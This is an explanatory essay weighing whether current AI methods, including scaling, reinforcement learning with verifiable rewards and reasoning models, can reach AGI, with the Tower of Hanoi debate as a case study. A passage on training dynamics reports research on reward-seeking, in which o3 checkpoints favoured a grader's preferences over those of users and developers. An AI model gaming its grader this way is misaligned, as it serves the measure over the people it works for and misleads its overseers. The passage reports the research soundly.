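# Whether Current AI Approaches, from Reasoning Models to Neural Cellular Automata, Are Sufficient for AGI

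## What the question asks: AGI, current approaches and three meanings of "sufficient"

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for an AI system that can do the cognitive work people do across nearly all fields. The strongest AI systems of 2026 are large language models (LLMs), neural networks that learn to predict text and are then trained further to become useful. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, credits the model of that name to years of work on "pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Researchers disagree about whether developing this approach further will lead to AGI, or whether AGI needs a different architecture or way of learning. The disagreement is partly about evidence and partly about words, because the two sides often mean different things by "AGI" and, less obviously, by "sufficient".

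### Three kinds of definition

The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition considers only output, so a system would qualify even if it did the work by strange means or with a great deal of supporting software. However, "most" and "economically valuable" are difficult to define. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) that what counts as valuable work depends on wages, regulation and labour markets, so the threshold shifts with the economy. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles that OpenAI published in 2026 put less weight on AGI than the charter did.

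*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives a psychometric definition, under which a system is AGI if it matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew from a century of test results. It covers ten broad abilities from the theory, including mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% in total and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5's scores varied widely between abilities. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to take in something new today and still have it next week. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights are a choice, and would rather people read the individual scores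 than the total.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", rather than as skill itself. His definition takes into account the system's priors (what it knows at the start), its experience (how much practice it gets) and how far the tasks differ from that practice. If two systems start with the same knowledge and get the same hours of practice on tasks their designers didn't know about, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent. The controls matter because a developer can reach almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, as chess programs showed long ago. On this view generality is a matter of degree, measured against the range of things humans can learn, so the definition is much better suited to comparing systems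 than to declaring that AGI has arrived.

A single system can easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. Suppose an AI did most office jobs better than the people who now hold them, but relied on external files because it could not store memories of its own. It would go a long way towards meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, but it could not score above 90% on the psychometric scale. A system could also score 100% on that scale and fall short of the charter's definition, because it would match a well-educated adult, who does not outperform surgeons at surgery or tax lawyers at tax law. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, as their definition covers neither specialised know-how nor physical skill.

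GPT-6 Astra is a real example of the same split. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that grew out of Chollet's definition, and its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was not unreasonable to feel "that we are now in the AGI era". The foundation that runs the benchmark replied that it was "not claiming that it is AGI", Information Age reported. Astra falls short on the economic side. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models the recurring work of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and marked the results as they would a colleague's. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led with an average of 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) then tried six models, including the successors of both leaders, and none met Epoch's standard for employees.

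One small organisation's tasks are a narrow sample of "most economically valuable work", and AI performance is improving. The Remote Labor Index measures the share of freelance projects that an AI agent can complete in full. The best result rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in under eight months, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Even a high score would not settle the economic question, because Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained to show that an AI could take over a whole profession.

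*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) made the comparison more systematically. It tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held under a definition based on task performance, failed under the psychometric and skill-acquisition definitions, and remained undecided under the economic definition because data on AI replacing labour were lacking. A single author chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the verdicts carry limited weight, but the differences among them are hard to dispute. Some researchers would set the bar lower still. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because the language models of the time could do things that nobody had directly trained them to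 do.

### From next-token prediction to reasoning models

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and adjusts the network's parameters (numbers, often hundreds of billions of them) to make that token slightly more probable. To write, the model picks a token from its predictions, adds it to the text and predicts again.

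The network inside is nearly always a transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Its central operation is attention. At each position in the text, the network computes a query and compares it with a key at every position available to it, which in a text predictor means the current position and those before it. The better the match, the more information flows from that position into the current one. Information can therefore pass directly from a name to a pronoun three pages later. A transformer repeats attention through many layers, with further processing in between.

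Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text. It is not obvious that this should produce general ability. The argument that it does is that text is about everything, so predicting it well takes more than grammar. For example, a system that can multiply can much more easily predict the token after "37 × 24 =". In Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas suggests that language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it also gains a much wider capacity. Joscha Bach, a researcher who worked on AGI long before the current boom, objects in the same article that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet. Chollet makes essentially the same objection, and both men could accept that the models have a wide range of skills while still considering them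 poor learners.

A transformer does a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so a model that must answer a hard question immediately can do very little computation first. Reasoning models are LLMs that get around this limit by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which they learn to do through reinforcement learning (training by reward instead of by example). Each extra token adds another pass through the network, and each pass can use the results already written. Researchers call this test-time compute, to distinguish it from the computation used in training. A developer who wants better answers can therefore train a bigger model for longer, let the same model think for longer, or do both.

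### What the 2022 scaling law predicts

Much of the confidence that more compute would bring better models came from scaling laws, formulas that relate a model's prediction error to its size and its training data. The most influential one came from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this equation to the results:

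$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, the average prediction error per token. If the model gives the true next token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is near zero for a confident correct prediction and large for a confident wrong one. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is not fully predictable. A/N^α is the extra error from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra error from the limited amount of training text. The fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. An E of 1.69 means that a perfect predictor would typically give the true token a probability of about 18%.

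Since α and β are small, halving the size term takes nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the data term takes about 12 times as much text. Training compute is roughly 6ND, so a developer with a fixed compute budget has to trade model size against the amount of text. Earlier work had recommended using ten times the compute to train a model 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. They tested this by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute budget as an existing model, Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Putting both models into the formula gives the following.

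| Model | Parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.052 | 0.251 | 1.99 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla won clearly on a wide range of tests, but later work has found problems with its scaling law. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the published constants fitted the data badly, partly because the fitting procedure had stopped too early. Their corrected fit still supports the advice to grow size and data together. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula predicts large runs poorly from small ones, and that the errors grow with the gap in compute. Developers also no longer follow the rule of about 20 tokens per parameter that came out of this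 work. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the rule minimises loss for a given training budget but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, so companies now train small models on far more text than the rule gives.

Even a perfect scaling law would not predict which abilities a model will have. Loss is an average over all the tokens in the data, and most tokens have little to do with any particular skill. Learning to multiply would improve a model's predictions only at the few places where a product appears, so the average would barely move. Getting slightly better at guessing commas might lower it just as much. The formula puts Chinchilla's loss less than 0.06 below Gopher's, yet Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, more than 7 points higher than Gopher. Chinchilla also predicted most kinds of text better than a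 rival model, Jurassic-1, but predicted a collection of mathematics problems worse. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) calls loss "an imperfect proxy" for performance on language tasks, and gives this as the reason Hoffmann and colleagues also checked their conclusions against such tasks. The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which reasoning models depend on.

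### Three meanings of "sufficient"

Read most literally, the question is whether current methods will reach AGI with only more compute and data. This is sufficiency by scaling. Scaling laws are the natural evidence for it, but they are weaker evidence than they look because they predict a model's loss, and predicting its abilities from that loss takes some other method. A single ability that stayed at zero as models grew would count heavily against sufficiency by scaling. The obvious candidate is long-term memory storage, on which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both score 0%.

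Few developers rely on scaling alone. They run the model inside a harness, software that supplies observations, stores notes and carries out the model's actions, and they give it search engines and other programs. Sufficiency with additions means that the same methods reach AGI once they have memory, tools and similar help. Hendrycks and colleagues call such help "capability contortions". They argue that giving a model ever longer texts to make up for missing memory is inefficient and fails when a task builds up days or weeks of context. Under OpenAI's charter, this objection matters only if the system does worse work as a result. Under a psychometric definition, it is close to decisive, because the test is meant to measure the model's own memory rather than its use of stored notes.

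It is also unclear where an addition ends and a new paradigm begins. A paradigm is a basic combination of architecture and training method, such as the pre-trained transformer. A file of notes is plainly an addition. But to supply missing memory, Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. Some researchers would call that an addition and others a different way of learning, so they could agree on every experimental result and still disagree about whether current approaches are sufficient for AGI.

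Sufficiency for research means that current methods are good enough to automate the research that finds whatever is missing, even if they could never amount to AGI themselves. Hendrycks and colleagues call the full version "Recursive AI", a system that carries out all AI research and development without human input, and they list it separately from AGI because either could come first. Someone can therefore consistently believe that language models lack something essential but will soon discover it, and so expect AGI early while agreeing with the critics about architecture. But automated research might not find the missing piece, because skill at improving existing methods does not guarantee skill at replacing them.

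Neural cellular automata (NCAs) raise a different question from reasoning models. An NCA is a grid of cells that all repeatedly apply the same small learned network to their own state and their neighbours' states. The architecture is experimental, and the leading models do not use it. Researchers can test finished reasoning models and argue about how much is still missing, but they have only small demonstrations of NCAs. They have yet to establish whether NCAs would work at a much larger scale or would give transformers something they lack.

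## How reasoning models are trained, and whether training adds new ability

Scaling laws describe pre-training, but reasoning models get much of their skill from a later stage, in which they practise on problems that a program can mark. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), and *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it as the dominant way to train reasoning models after pre-training. RLVR clearly raises scores, but researchers disagree about whether it gives a model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably. If it adds abilities, developers can scale RLVR as well as pre-training. Otherwise, new abilities have to come from pre-training, and more RLVR will eventually stop helping.

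### Learning from marked answers

OpenAI's o1 was among the first models to use the approach on a large scale, in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published its training method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a pre-trained model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and gave it no worked solutions to imitate. At each training step, the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 solutions to each. A program marked the solutions by comparing final answers with known ones in mathematics and by running the code against tests in programming. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for keeping its reasoning and its answer in separate, labelled parts.

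The marks become a training signal through a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each solution with the others for the same question. If r_i is the reward for solution i in a group of G solutions, its advantage is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Training raises the probability of every token in a solution if the solution's advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. Suppose the model generates eight solutions, of which two are correct (reward 1) and six are wrong (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each correct solution gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433, or −0.58. If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be +2.65, so training reinforces a correct solution more strongly when correct solutions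 are rare. If all eight are wrong or all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the question contributes nothing to training.

Two restraints stop the model from changing too fast. The first limits how much changing the probability of any one solution can improve the training objective in a single update. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. DeepSeek replaced that copy with the latest version every 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift but did not cap the total.

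DeepSeek ran this procedure for 10,400 steps, generating about 5.3 million solutions. The model it produced, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for strong high-school students. Choosing the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised its score to 86.7%. During training, its solutions grew steadily longer and it increasingly rechecked its work, often with the word "wait", although nobody had shown it how. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek built the main model, R1, in more stages. It trained the model on thousands of examples of readable reasoning, applied reinforcement learning, trained it again on selected outputs and other writing, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

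DeepSeek took the self-checking as evidence that a model can develop reasoning strategies by itself if it has the right incentives. Accuracy alone cannot confirm this, because it can rise without the model solving any new problems. A model that solves a problem in 1 of 50 tries before training and 40 of 50 afterwards scores far better on a problem it could already solve.

### What happens with hundreds of attempts

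The usual way to separate reach from reliability is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and the score on a benchmark is the average over its problems. Imagine a base model that solves each of 100 problems with probability 0.05. Its pass@1 is 5%, but its pass@256 is almost 100%. Now imagine that training produces a model that solves 70 of the problems with probability 0.9 and never solves the other 30. Its pass@1 is 63%, and its pass@256 is only 70%. The base model takes the lead at 24 attempts. Anyone who needs one good answer should use the trained model, but the base model can solve more of the problems.

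*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of crossover in real models. It compared models before and after RLVR, mostly Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on benchmarks for mathematics, programming and mathematics with images. Some tests allowed 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models scored higher at k = 1, but the base models generally overtook them somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, which mixes mathematics with physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

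To see how the gap develops, Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
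| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The model became much more reliable, while the range of problems it could solve shrank a little. But between steps 150 and 450, its pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems and only 3 on the new ones. At 128 questions per step, it had gone through each training problem about 29 times by step 450, whereas DeepSeek's run went through its questions 1.6 times. Some of the narrowing may therefore come from repeated training on a small set of problems. The narrowing also did not occur with every algorithm. Of the six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues compared, three ended marginally above the base model in pass@256 on the new problems.

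They had other evidence that the trained models relied on abilities the base models already had. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved all but one of the 20 that the trained model solved. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's solutions, although this check covered just two problems. Distillation, in which a model trains on the written reasoning of a stronger one, had a different effect. A model distilled from R1 scored well above its base model at every value of k tested.

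Yue and colleagues concluded that current RLVR does not take a model beyond what its base model can already do. If they are right, RLVR relies on abilities the model gained in pre-training, and scaling RLVR alone will stop helping once it has made full use of them. Scaling could still be sufficient for AGI, because developers can scale pre-training too, but that would depend mainly on pre-training. Distillation does not obviously help at the frontier, where the strongest model has no stronger teacher. RLVR does seem to have much of the base model's ability left to use, since pass@1 on the new problems after training was still more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256.

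Training that only makes a model more reliable at steps the base model could already do can also, in practice, give it a new ability. If a model gets each step of a 100-step task right 90% of the time, it completes the task about once in 38,000 attempts. At 99% per step, it completes the task more than a third of the time.

### Whether base models were guessing

AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random has a 64% chance of finding the right one within 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for lucky guesses. Their stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if the chain of thought (the written reasoning) and the answer are both correct. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version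 trained with RLVR, and used an 8-billion-parameter model to judge each piece of reasoning several times.

The base model caught up with the trained model on ordinary pass@k, as Yue and colleagues had found. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the stricter measure for AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 result is stronger evidence because that exam appeared after the base model's training data ended. The two models differed little on two easier benchmarks, since the base model could solve those problems properly within a few tries. The trained model showed no improvement on Minerva, which Wen and colleagues attribute to its training only on mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

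They also give a mathematical argument for why marking only the answer should improve the reasoning. Let p be the share of the model's solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, and β the chance that flawed reasoning does. If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, then in a large group the average advantages are

$$\text{sound: } \frac{(1-p)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma} \qquad\qquad \text{flawed: } \frac{-p(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}$$

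With p = 0.1, α = 0.9 and β = 0.2, sound solutions get +1.42 on average and flawed ones get −0.16. As long as α is larger than β, training favours sound reasoning without anyone having to check it. However, this argument only covers which of a model's existing kinds of solution will become more common. If p is zero, the model has no sound solutions for training to reinforce, and the formula gives no reason to expect any to appear.

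Yue and colleagues anticipated the guessing problem. They read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it had solved, and found at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of 25 problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and for 5 of 6 from AIME. These samples are small. The base models also overtook the trained ones on programming, where luck is a less likely explanation because it is nearly impossible to guess code that passes every test. But the evidence on code is mixed. Wen and colleagues point to AceReason-Nemotron, another 2025 model, which kept its lead over its base model on a newer version of the same programming benchmark.

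The stricter measure suggests that base models can do less, and RLVR contributes more, than pass@k implies. This supports scaling RLVR on problems like the ones a model practises on, although the Minerva result suggests the benefit may be limited on other problems. The study also covered only one pair of models and used a fallible model as the judge.

### Training for longer, or with more attempts

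Another possible explanation for Yue and colleagues' results is that the training stopped too early. Researchers at the chipmaker NVIDIA suspected that earlier experiments had used too few steps and too narrow a range of problems. In 2025 they developed Prolonged Reinforcement Learning (ProRL), which trains for much longer. According to NVIDIA's *Breaking Through Reinforcement Learning Training Limits with Scaling Rollouts in BroRL*, ProRL expanded the range of problems that models could solve. Wen and colleagues summarise the ProRL paper more cautiously, saying that the researchers found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss on pass@k.

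After thousands of steps of longer training, the model stopped improving or even got worse. NVIDIA's next method, BroRL, samples more solutions per problem. The share of problems that passed a filter for useful training signal rose from 41% to 62%, and NVIDIA reports higher accuracy with solutions that were more than 700 tokens shorter. This makes sense under GRPO because a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has an 85% chance of failing every attempt in a group of 16, but will almost always succeed at least once in a group of 512. On whether scaling is sufficient for AGI, the two methods suggest that more compute helps, but that how developers spend it matters a great deal.

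### What the 2026 studies add

Research in 2026 has mostly focused on when the narrowing happens and how to prevent it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) finds that the losses occur on problems the base model rarely solves. Repeated sampling can produce correct solutions to these problems, but they appear too rarely in the groups of answers sampled during training for the model to learn from them. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the model and can eliminate these rare solutions.

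Two theoretical papers explain why. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats training as moving probability between strategies that the model uses on many problems. Once strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 must lower the chance of success on some problem. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives a related effect, in which training can replace a correct strategy with a more general one. Both results concern simplified models of training, but they fit the measurements.

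*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) found that reinforcement learning had both good and bad effects in a game where a key usually works but the agent should sometimes switch to a hammer. Training made the models switch more where switching earned more reward, and on new problems it closed 74% to 95% of the gap in reward between the base model and the best possible play. But where the right switch was rare, training cut the base model's already small probability of choosing the hammer by a quarter to a half, because the key kept earning rewards and the models almost never tried the hammer.

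Developers can prevent some of this. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* describes a method that preserved the rare solutions by training normally on problems with enough correct solutions and keeping the model close to its base version on the risky ones. This method only protects abilities the model already has. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which controls the order of the problems, can take a model beyond its base. The paper agrees with Yue and colleagues that ordinary RLVR gets no signal from a problem the model never solves, and concludes that training needs some outside structure to make the first successes possible.

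Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) found in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* that one dominant pattern in the changes to a model's weights during reinforcement learning was enough to recover over 99% of the improvement in reasoning. This looks more like strengthening an existing ability than adding a new one, though a simple change to the weights could still have complicated effects on behaviour.

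These studies suggest that RLVR can build on an ability once the model occasionally succeeds at it, so more compute should help wherever it makes those first successes more likely. If the success rate on a task is effectively zero, running the same procedure for longer does not help.

### Reinforcement learning at industrial scale

Most of these experiments are much smaller than leading developers' training runs. The longest run in the table above used about 460,000 solutions, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026) describes a recent model, Beam, that used more than 100 million. Its developers pre-trained it on 6,144 chips for under four weeks, then ran reinforcement learning on about 10,500 chips for another four weeks. Lambert says reinforcement learning now generally uses more compute than pre-training, and models train in about a million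 environments (tasks or simulated settings that supply a reward).

The best sign that this spending works comes from OpenAI. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the analysts' newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of progress came from reinforcement learning and other training after the base model was finished. This does not refute Yue and colleagues, because nobody outside OpenAI can check whether GPT-4o would have solved the same problems in a thousand attempts. But it and the AI proofs of open mathematical problems in 2026 both suggest that any limit on what such training can add was high.

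Comparing reasoning models with base models is getting harder because developers now add a stage between pre-training and reinforcement learning. This stage, called mid-training, trains the model on high-quality text and examples of step-by-step reasoning. Lambert doubts that a "true base model" with hardly any reasoning ability still exists. Mid-training may also explain some of the differences between experiments. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) notes that RLVR works less well on Llama models than on Qwen models, and links this to research on the importance of mid-training.

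Several developers now train separate specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distil them into a single model, so even a leading model can learn from teachers that are stronger in their own fields. Yue and colleagues' sharp contrast between reinforcement learning and distillation matters less when one pipeline uses both. To judge whether scaling is sufficient for AGI, it is probably more useful to ask whether the whole pipeline keeps improving with compute than whether one stage can outdo the previous one.

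### Varied training and general strategies

The variety of training may matter as much as the amount. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common in a model. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

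Suppose a developer runs 10,000 rounds of practice, divided evenly among the training environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn a reward up to 1,000 times if there are 10 environments, but only 10 times if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere can earn a reward all 10,000 times in both cases, so variety helps training favor it over the tricks.

This is good news for sufficiency by scaling if the winning strategies are useful ones, such as checking an answer before giving it, because practice on many narrow tasks could then produce habits that carry over to new ones. But van der Weij and colleagues are concerned with a worse strategy, reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and aims for that. *Physics of RL*, an earlier study of a toy model, found that reward-seeking can come to dominate even from a very low starting probability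 if training is varied enough. So a rare strategy can become common if it is rewarded on enough tasks, though it must occur at least occasionally before training can reinforce it.

The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that when a grader's preferences conflicted with those of users or developers, versions of o3 from later in a reinforcement learning run followed the grader's more than earlier versions did. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find it. That was a small project on a different model, so the result may reflect Olmo's training more than a problem with the theory.

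## The Tower of Hanoi experiments: whether reasoning models reason or match patterns

The studies of what reinforcement learning adds relied mostly on published mathematics problems, and a model may have seen those problems, or similar ones, during training. In June 2025, researchers at Apple tried to avoid this problem by using puzzles that they could make harder one step at a time. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) found that reasoning models solved small versions of each puzzle but failed completely on larger ones, and suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". If so, reinforcement learning teaches models patterns that stop working outside a familiar range, and more of the same training would not lead to AGI.

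### Four puzzles and a collapse

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The player has to move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk, and then moves the other n − 1 on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves. That is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

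The number of moves needed grows more slowly in the other puzzles. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers swap places by sliding and jumping. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

Shojaee and colleagues compared two reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and DeepSeek-R1, with versions that answer without long reasoning. They also tested o3-mini and a smaller model distilled from R1. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and the Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. A simulator checked every move, and an attempt failed if it contained one illegal move.

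The results fell into three ranges of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better, even when both kinds were allowed the same total number of tokens. On hard puzzles, both scored zero. For the Tower of Hanoi, accuracy collapsed at about eight disks.

Two further findings made the paper famous. Reasoning models wrote more as the puzzles grew, then began to write less near the size at which their accuracy collapsed, even though most attempts were well under the token limit. This drop in length was largest in o3-mini and smaller in Claude. When the prompt included the solution algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, so that the model only had to follow it, accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size.

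The best evidence for pattern matching came from comparing puzzles. Claude almost always solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves, but failed a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of larger River Crossing puzzles because they are rare on the web.

### How small errors produce a sudden collapse

A sharp drop in accuracy need not mean that a model has stopped reasoning. If a model gets each move right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of a flawless solution is

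$$P(n) = p^{\,2^n - 1}$$

| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | about 0 | 1.7% | 66% |

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of solving the puzzle without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy per move, that chance is 77% with eight disks, 60% with nine, 36% with ten, 13% with eleven and 1.7% with twelve. On a graph this looks like a sudden loss of ability, although the model's error rate per move never changes. Cutting that error rate tenfold would let the model handle only three or four more disks with the same chance of success.

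However, a steady error rate does not fully explain Apple's results. With eight disks, the first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50, which suggests an error on about 2% of moves. At that rate, a model would solve the five-disk puzzle only about half the time, far less often than Claude did. The error rate per move was therefore probably higher in the larger puzzles.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, studied this kind of failure with a much simpler task. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, then named words from it and asked for a running total of their numbers. The task required no planning, only the execution of known steps. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But without written reasoning, even the best of the small open models they tested, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within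 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The error rate also rose as the task went on. When Sinha and colleagues planted wrong answers in a model's record of earlier turns, it made more mistakes later, and larger models were just as vulnerable. Reasoning models did not show this effect, so it may not explain Apple's results. They could also complete much longer tasks. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers in a single answer and still reach the right total at least 80% of the time. By the same standard, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the error rate were constant, GPT-5's result would imply an accuracy of about 99.99% per step. Addition is less demanding than the Tower of Hanoi because a model can add the numbers in any order. Still, such large differences between models of the same general kind suggest that the limit depends on the model and can change.

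### Objections and replies

The best-known reply was Lawsen's *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which argued that Apple had tested how much a model could write out rather than how well it could reason. Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen also objected to measuring difficulty by the number of moves, because each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule. A River Crossing puzzle may take fewer moves but have many more ways to go wrong.

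Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version of their paper that the models failed long before they ran out of space. This is convincing for eight disks, where 255 moves would take roughly 2,600 tokens at about ten tokens per move. It is less convincing for the largest puzzles, since 13 disks would need about 82,000 tokens, more than the token limit, and the prompt told models to include complete move lists in their reasoning as well. The revised paper leaves out Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks.

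On the use of code, the researchers replied that programs for the Tower of Hanoi are probably in the training data, so writing one is weak evidence of reasoning. This is a fair point, but it also weakens their own case. If the models had already learned the algorithm, putting it in the prompt would add nothing new, so its failure to help is not surprising. They repeated the test on Checker Jumping, where models are less likely to know the solution, and again found no benefit. But the algorithm they supplied there was a search procedure that tries possible moves and backs up when it gets stuck, and following it by hand could take far more work than carrying out the final solution.

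Critics also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles the models failed were impossible, because a boat for three people is too small for six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles and noted that most of the models had already failed with three pairs.

Another objection was that models usually pick each token partly by chance, so an unlucky choice becomes likely over thousands of tokens. The researchers reran DeepSeek-R1 so that it always picked its most probable token. It still collapsed at eight disks, where the ordinary version had solved 18% of attempts. This rules out random sampling as the main cause of the collapse, though a model's most probable token can also be wrong.

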